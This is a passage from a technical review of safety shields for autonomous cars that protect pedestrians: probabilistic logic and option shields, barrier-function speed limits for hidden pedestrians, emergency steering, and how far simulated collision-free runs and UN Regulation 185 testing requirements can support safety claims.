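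A short calculation shows when the shield still helps. Let p(a) be the shield's estimate that command a is safe and q(a) the true chance. Reweighting changes the policy's true chance of a safe choice by

Cov(p, q) / mean(p)

where the policy's own probabilities supply the weights. The covariance is positive if the shield tends to give higher estimates to the commands that really are safer. The estimates can therefore all be too high or too low without making the car less safe. The danger comes from errors that reverse the order, like the shadow.

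ProbLog also treats the basic facts as independent unless the rules connect them. Low sun could blind a camera in several directions at once, and a shield that multiplies the separate probabilities would then underestimate the chance that all the readings are wrong.

### Shielding a manoeuvre instead of a single command

A command can be safe now but lead to danger a few seconds later. Ascari and colleagues give the example of accelerating towards a green light, which may leave the car too little room to stop when the light turns red. Their method, probabilistic option shielding, evaluates whole manoeuvres.

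An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Each option specifies where it can start, which command it gives in each state and when it ends. The policy chooses an option, and the car follows it until it ends. The shield uses the same formula as before to reweight the choice between options, but it doesn't check the individual commands within an option.

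For each way an option could unfold, the chance that it stays safe is the product of the safety chances at each step. For example, four steps with safety chances of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 1 give a product of 0.855. The option's overall chance of being safe is the average of these products over all the ways it could unfold.

Calculating this average directly would require a model of how the surroundings change. Ascari and colleagues instead train a critic, a table or neural network that estimates each option's safety from experience. After every step, the program moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

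y = P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · estimate for the next state]

P(safe | s, a) comes from the logical rules, and β is the probability that the option ends in the next state.

Suppose an option takes three steps and passes a pedestrian on the last one, where the chance of being safe is 0.2. For simplicity, assume the critic replaces its old estimate with each new target. After the first drive, its estimate for the last step is 0.2. The middle step gets the target 1 × 0.2 on the second drive, and the first step gets the same target on the third. From then on, the shield can take the danger into account before the car sets off.

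The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The car could drive to the next junction in any of four directions. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map had 43 by 43 cells and included a military zone that the car was never allowed to enter. The smaller map had 23 by 23 cells, and on it the car repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 to crudely simulate momentum.

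Ascari and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps. On the larger map, option shielding with a critic trained in advance kept violations close to zero. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, there were 87% fewer violations than with an unshielded policy choosing between the same options. The ordinary probabilistic logic shield also led to few violations there, but its policy never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, where both kinds of shield solved the task, option shielding reduced violations by 98% with the pretrained critic and by 75% with the critic trained alongside the policy.

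The sensors were free of noise and the rules were correct, so these results don't show that the method can handle noisy sensors. The critic's only inputs were the car's coordinates and whether it was school time, so it could learn which streets were dangerous in one city. The researchers did not test the method in CARLA, but they name such a test as a possible next step.

Their theorem states that each option has exactly one correct safety value, and that applying the exact formula repeatedly will find it, provided the option can't last forever. The theorem still holds if the perception probabilities are wrong, but the value then doesn't measure the actual risk. Small errors also compound over many steps. If the estimated chance of safety is 0.99 at each of 20 steps, the option scores 0.82, but if the true chance is 0.95, the score should be 0.36.

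### Turning hidden pedestrians into a limit on acceleration

Neither kind of logic shield has a rule for a person the sensors can't detect at all. Wang and colleagues' method deals with this case by adjusting the car's speed to the chance that someone will walk out from behind an obstruction.

The central quantity is Ψ, the chance that the car avoids a collision for the next ten seconds, given what it can observe. While no pedestrian is in view, Ψ depends only on the car's position and speed. The researchers estimate it before the drive:

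1. Choose a starting position and speed for the car.
2. Simulate a drive with pedestrians who appear at random times. The car keeps its speed and brakes when a pedestrian comes into view.
3. Repeat the simulation many times and store the share of drives without a collision.
4. Do the same for other positions, 2 metres apart, and other speeds, 0.5 m/s apart.

During the real drive, the controller looks up Ψ in the resulting table. It also compares neighbouring entries to find out how Ψ changes with the car's position p and speed v. The car's acceleration u must then satisfy

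(dΨ/dv) · u + (dΨ/dp) · v ≥ −η · (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where ε is the tolerated risk and η is a positive constant, 0.2 in the main tests. This is a control barrier function whose margin is the difference between the chance of staying safe and the required minimum.

Suppose the tolerated risk is 10% and the car is approaching a parked lorry at 8 m/s. Ψ has fallen to 0.88. It drops by another 0.01 for each metre the car advances and by 0.05 for each extra metre per second of speed. The condition becomes

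−0.05u − 0.08 ≥ 0.004

so u can be at most −1.68, and the car has to brake at 1.68 m/s² or harder. If the car is so close that driving faster would make it safer, dΨ/dv is positive and the same condition sets a minimum acceleration. In one of two sample drives, the car slowed down on the approach and accelerated once it had passed a critical point. In the other, its chance of staying safe was already high enough, so it kept to its target speed.

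Under the theorem, if the car starts with at least a 1 − ε chance of staying safe over the next ten seconds and always meets the condition, that chance never falls below 1 − ε. This is an average over everything that might happen, so the chance on a particular drive can be lower. The bound applies separately to each ten-second period, so the risk over a long drive can be much higher than ε.

The published algorithm is less strict than the theorem because it enforces the condition only when Ψ is at or below the required minimum. Above that minimum, the car follows its normal controller, even if Ψ is dropping fast.

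### The comparison in CARLA

Wang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at a junction where a parked truck hides a crosswalk. Pedestrians emerge from behind the truck and cross at a constant 1 m/s. The first starts after about 1.5 seconds on average (before the researchers excluded impossible values), and the others follow at intervals of about 6 seconds. The car detects visible pedestrians without error and their movement is completely predictable, so the test isolates uncertainty about whether anyone is behind the truck.

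The researchers compared the method with five others, using five combinations of starting distance and speed and 50 drives for each. The tolerated risk was 5% in two of the combinations and 10% in the other three. The table gives averages over all five:

| Method | Drives without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit based on Ψ | 99.2% | 21.6 s |
| Brake briefly whenever there is any hidden risk | 99.2% | 37.7 s |
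| Always stop at the junction | 96.0% | 29.9 s |
| Plan for the worst hidden pedestrian | 89.2% | 33.6 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving policy | 62.6% | 22.6 s |
| Hold a set speed, brake for visible pedestrians | 80.0% | 17.7 s |

The new method was as safe as the most cautious one and took 43% less time. It stayed within the tolerated risk in every combination. However, 50 drives are too few to confirm a 5% limit, because the true risk could be almost 6% even if none of them ended in a collision.

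The comparison put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues used a version of TransFuser that other researchers had trained on different scenarios, and they suggest this may explain its collisions. The planner that assumed the worst about hidden pedestrians relied on an inaccurate model of the car, which caused some of its collisions. The comparison included no game-based shield like Cano Córdoba's, so we can't tell how one would have performed.

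The new method's probabilities were also accurate because the simulations used to make its table had the same distribution of pedestrians as the test. The car drove at different speeds in further drives with more varied arrival times and with no pedestrians. The controller relies only on the table until someone comes into view, so the researchers presumably made a new table for each case. They did not report a test where the pedestrians followed a different distribution from the one used to make the table.

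Such a table could be badly wrong outside a school if the simulated pedestrians were based on a quiet road, and the theorem's guarantee would then apply only to the quiet road. A weaker guarantee still holds if the table's error has a known limit. If every entry is within 5 percentage points of the truth, a car that keeps the table's value at 90% or more has at least an 85% chance of staying safe. But the method doesn't provide such a limit, and an estimate of how often people step out from behind parked lorries in one place may not hold in another.

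### What to do when a pedestrian appears too late

Even a car that approaches carefully sometimes gets too close to a pedestrian to stop. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) developed a system for this situation and tested it on a real car. The team included researchers from TNO, Bosch and universities in Ingolstadt and Eindhoven.

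The system resembles a post-shield that can steer as well as brake. The car follows its normal path until the system predicts a collision. The system then generates a set of possible manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each and carries out the one with the lowest risk. It does not require that risk to be below a threshold.

Risk here means expected severity. At each future moment, the system draws many possible positions for the pedestrian from the predicted distribution and counts the share q in which the pedestrian and the car would overlap. It then calculates

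risk = W · ½ · |m_c·v_c² − m_p·v_p²| · q

where m and v are the masses and speeds of the car (c) and the pedestrian (p). The weight W can make an impact with the front of the car count more than one with its side. The system adds up the risks for all the moments in the prediction.

With W set to 1, a 1,500 kg car travelling at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) has a collision severity of about 143 kilojoules, so a 10% chance of a collision gives a risk of 14.3. If the car brakes to 5 m/s, the severity falls to about 19 kilojoules, and even a 60% chance of a collision gives a risk of only 11.2. The system would choose the lower speed, although a collision is six times as likely. The shields in the earlier sections treat all collisions alike, so they do not favour braking once a collision is unavoidable.

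When the system has fewer than three observations of a pedestrian, it assumes that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. After that, it predicts the path with a neural network, and switches to a second network trained on noisy data when the tracking looks unreliable. In tests on 40,930 recorded pedestrian paths, artificial noise increased the ordinary network's error at 1.1 seconds by 461%, compared with 65% for the network trained on noisy data.

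### Deciding under uncertainty

Tolksdorf and colleagues first tested their system's decisions in simulation without carrying them out. A pedestrian walked straight across the road, and at each of 200 moments the system chose between continuing, braking and steering. The researchers compared its choices with the correct ones while making the predicted path increasingly uncertain. They also tested an older risk measure that depends on the distance to the pedestrian and ignores uncertainty.

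When the expected point of collision with the pedestrian was the middle of the car's front, the new measure made correct decisions more often than the other measure at every level of uncertainty. When it was the front right corner, the two measures did about equally well. Removing a preliminary check greatly improved the new measure's performance in both cases.

That check uses a single predicted path for the pedestrian. If this path misses the car, the system never calculates the risk, even if most of the other possible paths would lead to a collision. This discards the uncertainty too early, as a shield does when it rounds a 0.4 probability of a pedestrian down to zero. The check stays in place in normal operation because it saves computing time.

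### Tests with a dummy pedestrian

On the test track, the car approached at 13.8 m/s while a dummy moved out from behind an obstruction at 1.67 m/s. The researchers varied the distance between the obstruction and the road to control how late the car could detect the dummy.

When the obstruction was 3.65 metres from the road, braking was the right response, and the car avoided a collision by braking in 64.7% of runs. At 1.25 metres, the dummy needed only about 0.75 seconds to reach the road, which was too little time for the car to stop, but the car avoided the dummy by steering within its lane in 88.2% of runs. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 15 successes in 17 runs, so they are rough estimates.

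The system intervened in half of the runs where the dummy would have passed just in front of the car without being hit. Tolksdorf and colleagues had tuned it to be cautious and consider these unnecessary interventions acceptable. On a busy street, though, people often pass close to cars, and a system that swerves or brakes for half of them would be hard to use.

In separate runs, the car could only brake or only steer. With the obstruction 2 metres from the lane, braking avoided more collisions than steering. At 1.5 metres steering avoided more, and at 1 metre it avoided just one. Whenever steering failed, the dummy hit the side of the car instead of the front. In accident data cited in the study, the share of pedestrians killed or seriously injured was about half as high for side impacts one metre behind the front as for frontal impacts.

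Tolksdorf and colleagues give no formal guarantee against collisions that wrong perception probabilities could invalidate, but these can make their system choose the wrong manoeuvre. The limit on how fast the car may turn still holds, because it doesn't depend on the pedestrian's predicted position. The researchers set this limit so that a human driver could take over if the system failed. The rule that the car must stay in its lane is less reliable, because it depends on the car detecting the lane markings correctly.

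## What does a collision-free simulation prove?

Most shields for cars have never left a simulator, although Cano Córdoba notes that some researchers have begun to use small-scale cars. The evidence that a shielded car would be safe on a road therefore usually consists of a proof about a model and some simulated drives without a collision. This evidence is enough only if three things are true:

1. The shield's model covers everything that happens in the simulator.
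2. The simulator behaves like the road.
3. The simulated scenarios include the situations that matter on the road.

### When something happens that the model excludes

In the CARLA crosswalk model, a pedestrian moves at most 1 metre per half-second step. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its readings are up to date, the shield has to start braking when a pedestrian who might walk towards the car is 37 metres away. The model does not cover a child who runs towards the car at 4 m/s, or 2 metres per step.

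In the first half second, the car brakes to 9 m/s and covers 4.75 metres while the child covers 2. The gap is then 30.25 metres, but the winning region at 9 m/s begins at 31.25 metres, so the shield's table has no allowed command for this state, even though the child has exceeded the model's speed limit for only half a second.

The shield's behaviour is undefined here, so what the car does depends on how the programmer handled a missing entry. If the program brakes only as hard as the model assumes, the car hits the child three seconds later at just under 3 m/s. If the program passes on the policy's command and that command is to coast, the car hits the child after 2.3 seconds at 9 m/s. The proof holds for both programs because it doesn't cover this situation.

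Some departures from the model are harmless. If the child runs for one step while the car is still 60 metres away, the next state is still inside the winning region. The table depends only on the present state, so the guarantee resumes from there if the child slows to a speed that the model allows. Departures are more dangerous near the edge of the winning region, and a shield that intervenes as late as possible lets the car drive up to that edge. Late data add to the danger because, with readings 1.5 seconds old, the shield allows for 3 metres of movement since the last reading, but the child may have run 6 metres.

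Some situations don't appear in the table. The CARLA models only cover speeds up to 20 m/s, and Cano Córdoba capped the speed in his car-park model slightly above the speed limit. The intersection model can't represent a third car. Engineers have to test any fallback for these cases separately, because the shield's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Researchers can measure how often the simulator departs from the model by logging every simulated step and checking whether the model lists it. Cano Córdoba gives no such count for his CARLA model. A probabilistic shield needs a stricter check because its probabilities must also be right. For example, outcomes that the model gives a 5% probability should occur about 5% of the time.

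### When the simulator differs from the road

A model can match its simulator perfectly and still be wrong about real roads. For example, the digital twin behind the car-park shield simulates a car on an empty road, so comparing the shield's model with the twin can't reveal errors in the pedestrian model.

Camera images are hard to simulate. In Autonomous Vehicle International, Matt Daley, technical director of the simulation company rFpro, describes software that reproduces reflections, shadows, motion blur and the distortion from recording a moving scene line by line. The simulation cannot run in real time at this level of detail. The car-park shield received pedestrians' positions directly from the simulator, so more realistic images would not have affected it. On a real road, the same shield would depend on a detector, in which these effects can cause errors.

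A policy may also score well because the simulator is too easy, as happened with the steering policy that Voogd and colleagues trained with a simple vehicle model.

Recent evidence on the gap between simulated and physical tests comes mostly from driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the car. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares the two kinds of test for driver-assistance features, aiming to move approval tests entirely into simulation. It describes physical tests as accurate but costly, slow and hard to extend to many situations. Even close agreement between the two wouldn't show that a simulator can replace road tests of a driverless car, which has to handle far more situations by itself.

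Tolksdorf and colleagues counted collisions with the dummy only in their track tests, so their emergency-steering results don't show how far simulation and reality differ. Measuring that gap requires running the same scenario in both settings. If the simulated car avoided the dummy in 95% of runs and the real one in 65%, for example, the simulator would be overstating the avoidance rate by 30 percentage points.

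### How many collision-free runs are enough?

Suppose a car collides with an unknown probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all end without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

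| Runs without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | The Prescan drives with only the shield, if none ended in a collision |
| 100 | 3% | |
| 500 | 0.6% | Zoon's test of each shield-trained policy type in traffic |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | The T-junction simulations of Bouton and colleagues |

The bound means that a car with a collision rate of 3% or more would get through 100 runs without a collision at most 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero. A single collision raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer who sees one needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

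The length of a collision-free run also limits what it proves. Zoon's 500 drives covered at most about 90 kilometres, so they can't rule out one collision every 30 kilometres. To show that a car has fewer than one collision per million kilometres, its developers would have to simulate three million kilometres without a collision.

The formula requires independent runs. If a simulator has no randomness, 100 repetitions of the same drive provide no more evidence than one. If engineers repair the software after each collision and rerun the same scenarios until all of them pass, they have fitted the software to those scenarios and need new ones to estimate its collision rate.

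The same bound applies to the match between a shield's model and the simulator. A hundred 20-second drives contain 4,000 half-second steps. If the model allows all 4,000, the bound implies that at most 0.075% of steps in general fall outside the model, treating the steps as independent. A ten-minute journey has 1,200 steps, so at that rate it could still contain about one that the model excludes.

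### Why the bound applies only to the scenarios sampled

Suppose a shield fails one time in ten when a child runs towards the car but prevents every other collision. If one in 500 randomly chosen drives includes such a child, the collision rate is 0.02%. A test of 3,000 of these drives then has a 55% chance of ending without a collision, and the resulting upper bound of 0.1% on the collision rate would be correct.

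If the car drives past a school where one drive in ten includes a running child, the collision rate is 1%, ten times the bound, even though the car and the shield are the same.

Running more random drives is an inefficient way to find this weakness. In 300 runs that all include a running child, the shield would fail about 30 times. After the engineers repair it, 300 new runs without a collision would bound the failure rate in such drives at 1%. If a child runs towards the car in one in ten drives on a particular street, these encounters would cause collisions in at most 1% × 1/10 = 0.1% of drives there. This calculation requires reliable data on how common each situation is, and the engineers have to repeat it for every situation that could cause a collision.

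### Random, hand-built and searched scenarios

Only random scenarios can directly support an estimate of the collision rate, provided that they resemble real traffic. *Evaluation of Pedestrian Safety in a High-Fidelity Simulation Environment Framework* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a crowded Chinese intersection in CARLA. It draws vehicle speeds and spacing from distributions fitted to almost 30,000 real-world data points, and varies pedestrian speeds by age, gender and attitude to risk.

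Even such careful sampling can miss important cases. Ma and colleagues left out children under 12 because they had too little data on them. They also report an average walking speed of 4.46 m/s for teenagers, compared with 1.46 m/s for people aged 19 to 30. The teenagers' speed is a running pace and may be a misprint. If the simulator uses it, a typical simulated teenager moves at more than twice the maximum speed in the Graz experiments' crosswalk model.

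Hand-built scenarios concentrate on known dangers. Ma and colleagues chose three for their test, based on experience and inspection. In the first, a pedestrian crosses the road from behind another vehicle. In the second, the pedestrian is also hidden but jaywalks, so the approaching car has no reason to slow down. In the third, the pedestrian stands close to a waiting vehicle in clothes of the same colour, which makes detection difficult for both camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). A few such runs can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones, but they include only the dangers their designers thought of, and they don't give a collision rate unless it is known how often each situation occurs.

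In an adversarial search, a program looks for collisions. It might vary when a pedestrian sets off and how fast she walks, record the smallest gap between her and the car in each run, and try new values close to those that gave the smallest gaps. It repeats this until it finds a collision or runs out of time. A collision proves that the car has a weakness but doesn't show how often that weakness matters. If the search finds no collision, the 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the program used earlier runs to choose later ones. Another search method might still find a collision.

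A search for collisions is particularly informative for a deterministic shield, because engineers can first restrict the pedestrian to moves that the shield's model allows. The theorem rules out collisions in the model, so any collision in the simulator must come from a mismatch between the model and the simulator, a programming error, or a start outside the winning region. The engineers can then raise the pedestrian's top speed until the first collision occurs, which shows the shield's safety margin. Cano Córdoba reports no such search.

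These methods work best in combination. *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), an international standard for driverless cars published in Britain by BSI, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. According to BSI, its criteria include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how much of the system's intended use the tests cover.

### What to measure besides collisions

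A collision count means little without an unshielded baseline, which the Graz tests in CARLA and Prescan lack. Researchers should run each scenario with and without the shield. If the unshielded car collides in 30 of 100 scenarios and the shielded car in none, the shield prevented 30 collisions. If neither car collides, the scenarios were too easy to show whether the shield helps.

Ma and colleagues call the collision rate intuitive but one-sided, because a near miss can frighten a pedestrian even if nobody gets hurt. Near misses are also more common than collisions, so a small test can reveal more about them. If a shield reduces near misses from 20 to 8 in 100 runs, the drop is unlikely to be chance, whereas a drop from one collision to none could easily be. Ma and colleagues record the distance at which the car first detects the pedestrian, since a greater distance leaves more time to react.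 The smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the drive would measure the near miss directly.

For collisions that do occur, they estimate the chance of injury from the car's speed V and the pedestrian's age A:

P(injury) = P(collision) · eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

A collision at 30 km/h has a 28% chance of injuring a 30-year-old and a 55% chance of injuring a 70-year-old. At 50 km/h, the chance for the 30-year-old rises to 75%. A shield that slows the car therefore helps even when it can't prevent the collision, but a collision count wouldn't show this.

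A car that never moves has no collisions, so a test also has to report progress, such as journey time or distance covered. The number and length of interventions help explain any delay. Researchers can compare each intervention with the unshielded run to see whether the car would have passed safely without it. Even if it would have, a deterministic shield may have been right to intervene, because a pedestrian could have acted differently.

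Harsh braking needs its own measure because the average acceleration that Cano Córdoba reports for Prescan can't distinguish a hard stop from a gentle one. This average depends only on the total change in speed. Suppose one car stops from 2.8 m/s by braking at 7 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, and another brakes at 1 m/s² for 2.8 seconds. Over a 20-second drive, both average 0.14 m/s². Their average jerk differs, at 0.7 m/s³ for the first car and 0.1 m/s³ for the second. The hardest braking in each drive would show the difference most directly.

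A shield's guarantee holds only while sensing and computing together take no longer than the delay it was designed for, so the longest computing time matters more than the average.

Simulated pedestrians should also react to the car. Ma and colleagues observed that when a vehicle approaches, some people don't notice the danger and keep walking at the same speed, some hurry to cross first, and some step back. A deterministic shield can handle all three if the movements stay within its model's limits, because it accounts for every move the model allows. A probabilistic shield may need new probabilities. Cano Córdoba's car-park model, for example, can't represent someone who speeds up because the car has slowed down. If simulated pedestrians always step back, the shield could get credit for collisions that the pedestrians avoided.

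### What UN rules ask of simulation

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted two identical sets of rules in separate votes because each set belongs to a different international agreement with its own members.

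One set is draft UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. A UN official quoted by CTV News expects this to happen in January 2027.

The other set is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, says that after a vote in favour, each member country is expected to start its own process for putting all or part of the text into national rules. A country that can't do so tells the forum why.

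Regulation No. 185 would require a driving system to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver. The electrive article *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation would not automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads.

Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft of the global technical regulation sets no single numerical pass mark. The evidence has to come from virtual, track and real-world tests, according to a summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

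Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in strict requirements. The paragraphs refer to the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions that the system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather:

- Manufacturers must describe how they identify and generate scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. They must use real data, expert knowledge and random sampling (paragraph 5.3.2.13).
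- They must set out the metrics and targets by which they judge whether their tests cover the operational design domain (7.3.2.16(a)).
- Assessors check whether the virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case (8.3.2.1.2).
- The tests must reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including some at and beyond the boundaries of the operational design domain (8.3.1.4(g)).

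A manufacturer can therefore use simulation as evidence, but can't rely on it alone. If it reported that a car completed 3,000 simulated drives without a collision, it would also need to explain how it chose the drives and what they covered.

The simulator also has to be credible. Experts are preparing a guidance document for both sets of rules, and a draft was due before the responsible working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft covers ways to assess a simulator's credibility without creating new obligations. One proposed explanation would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, within the scope and capability of the software (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

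The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which help a driver who remains responsible for the car, has an annex on the credibility of simulation software (text on EUR-Lex). *Navigating DCAS Regulations*, a guide from the simulation company Applied Intuition, explains that manufacturers are expected to carry out the prescribed tests physically. Once the software has passed a rigorous assessment, they may use simulation for certain scenarios that are hard to reproduce.

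A manufacturer's operational design domain may be much wider than the shield's model. A child running at 4 m/s is foreseeable on any city street, but the Graz crosswalk model excludes this case. To use the shield, the manufacturer would have to enlarge the model, or define a fallback for such cases and show that it works.
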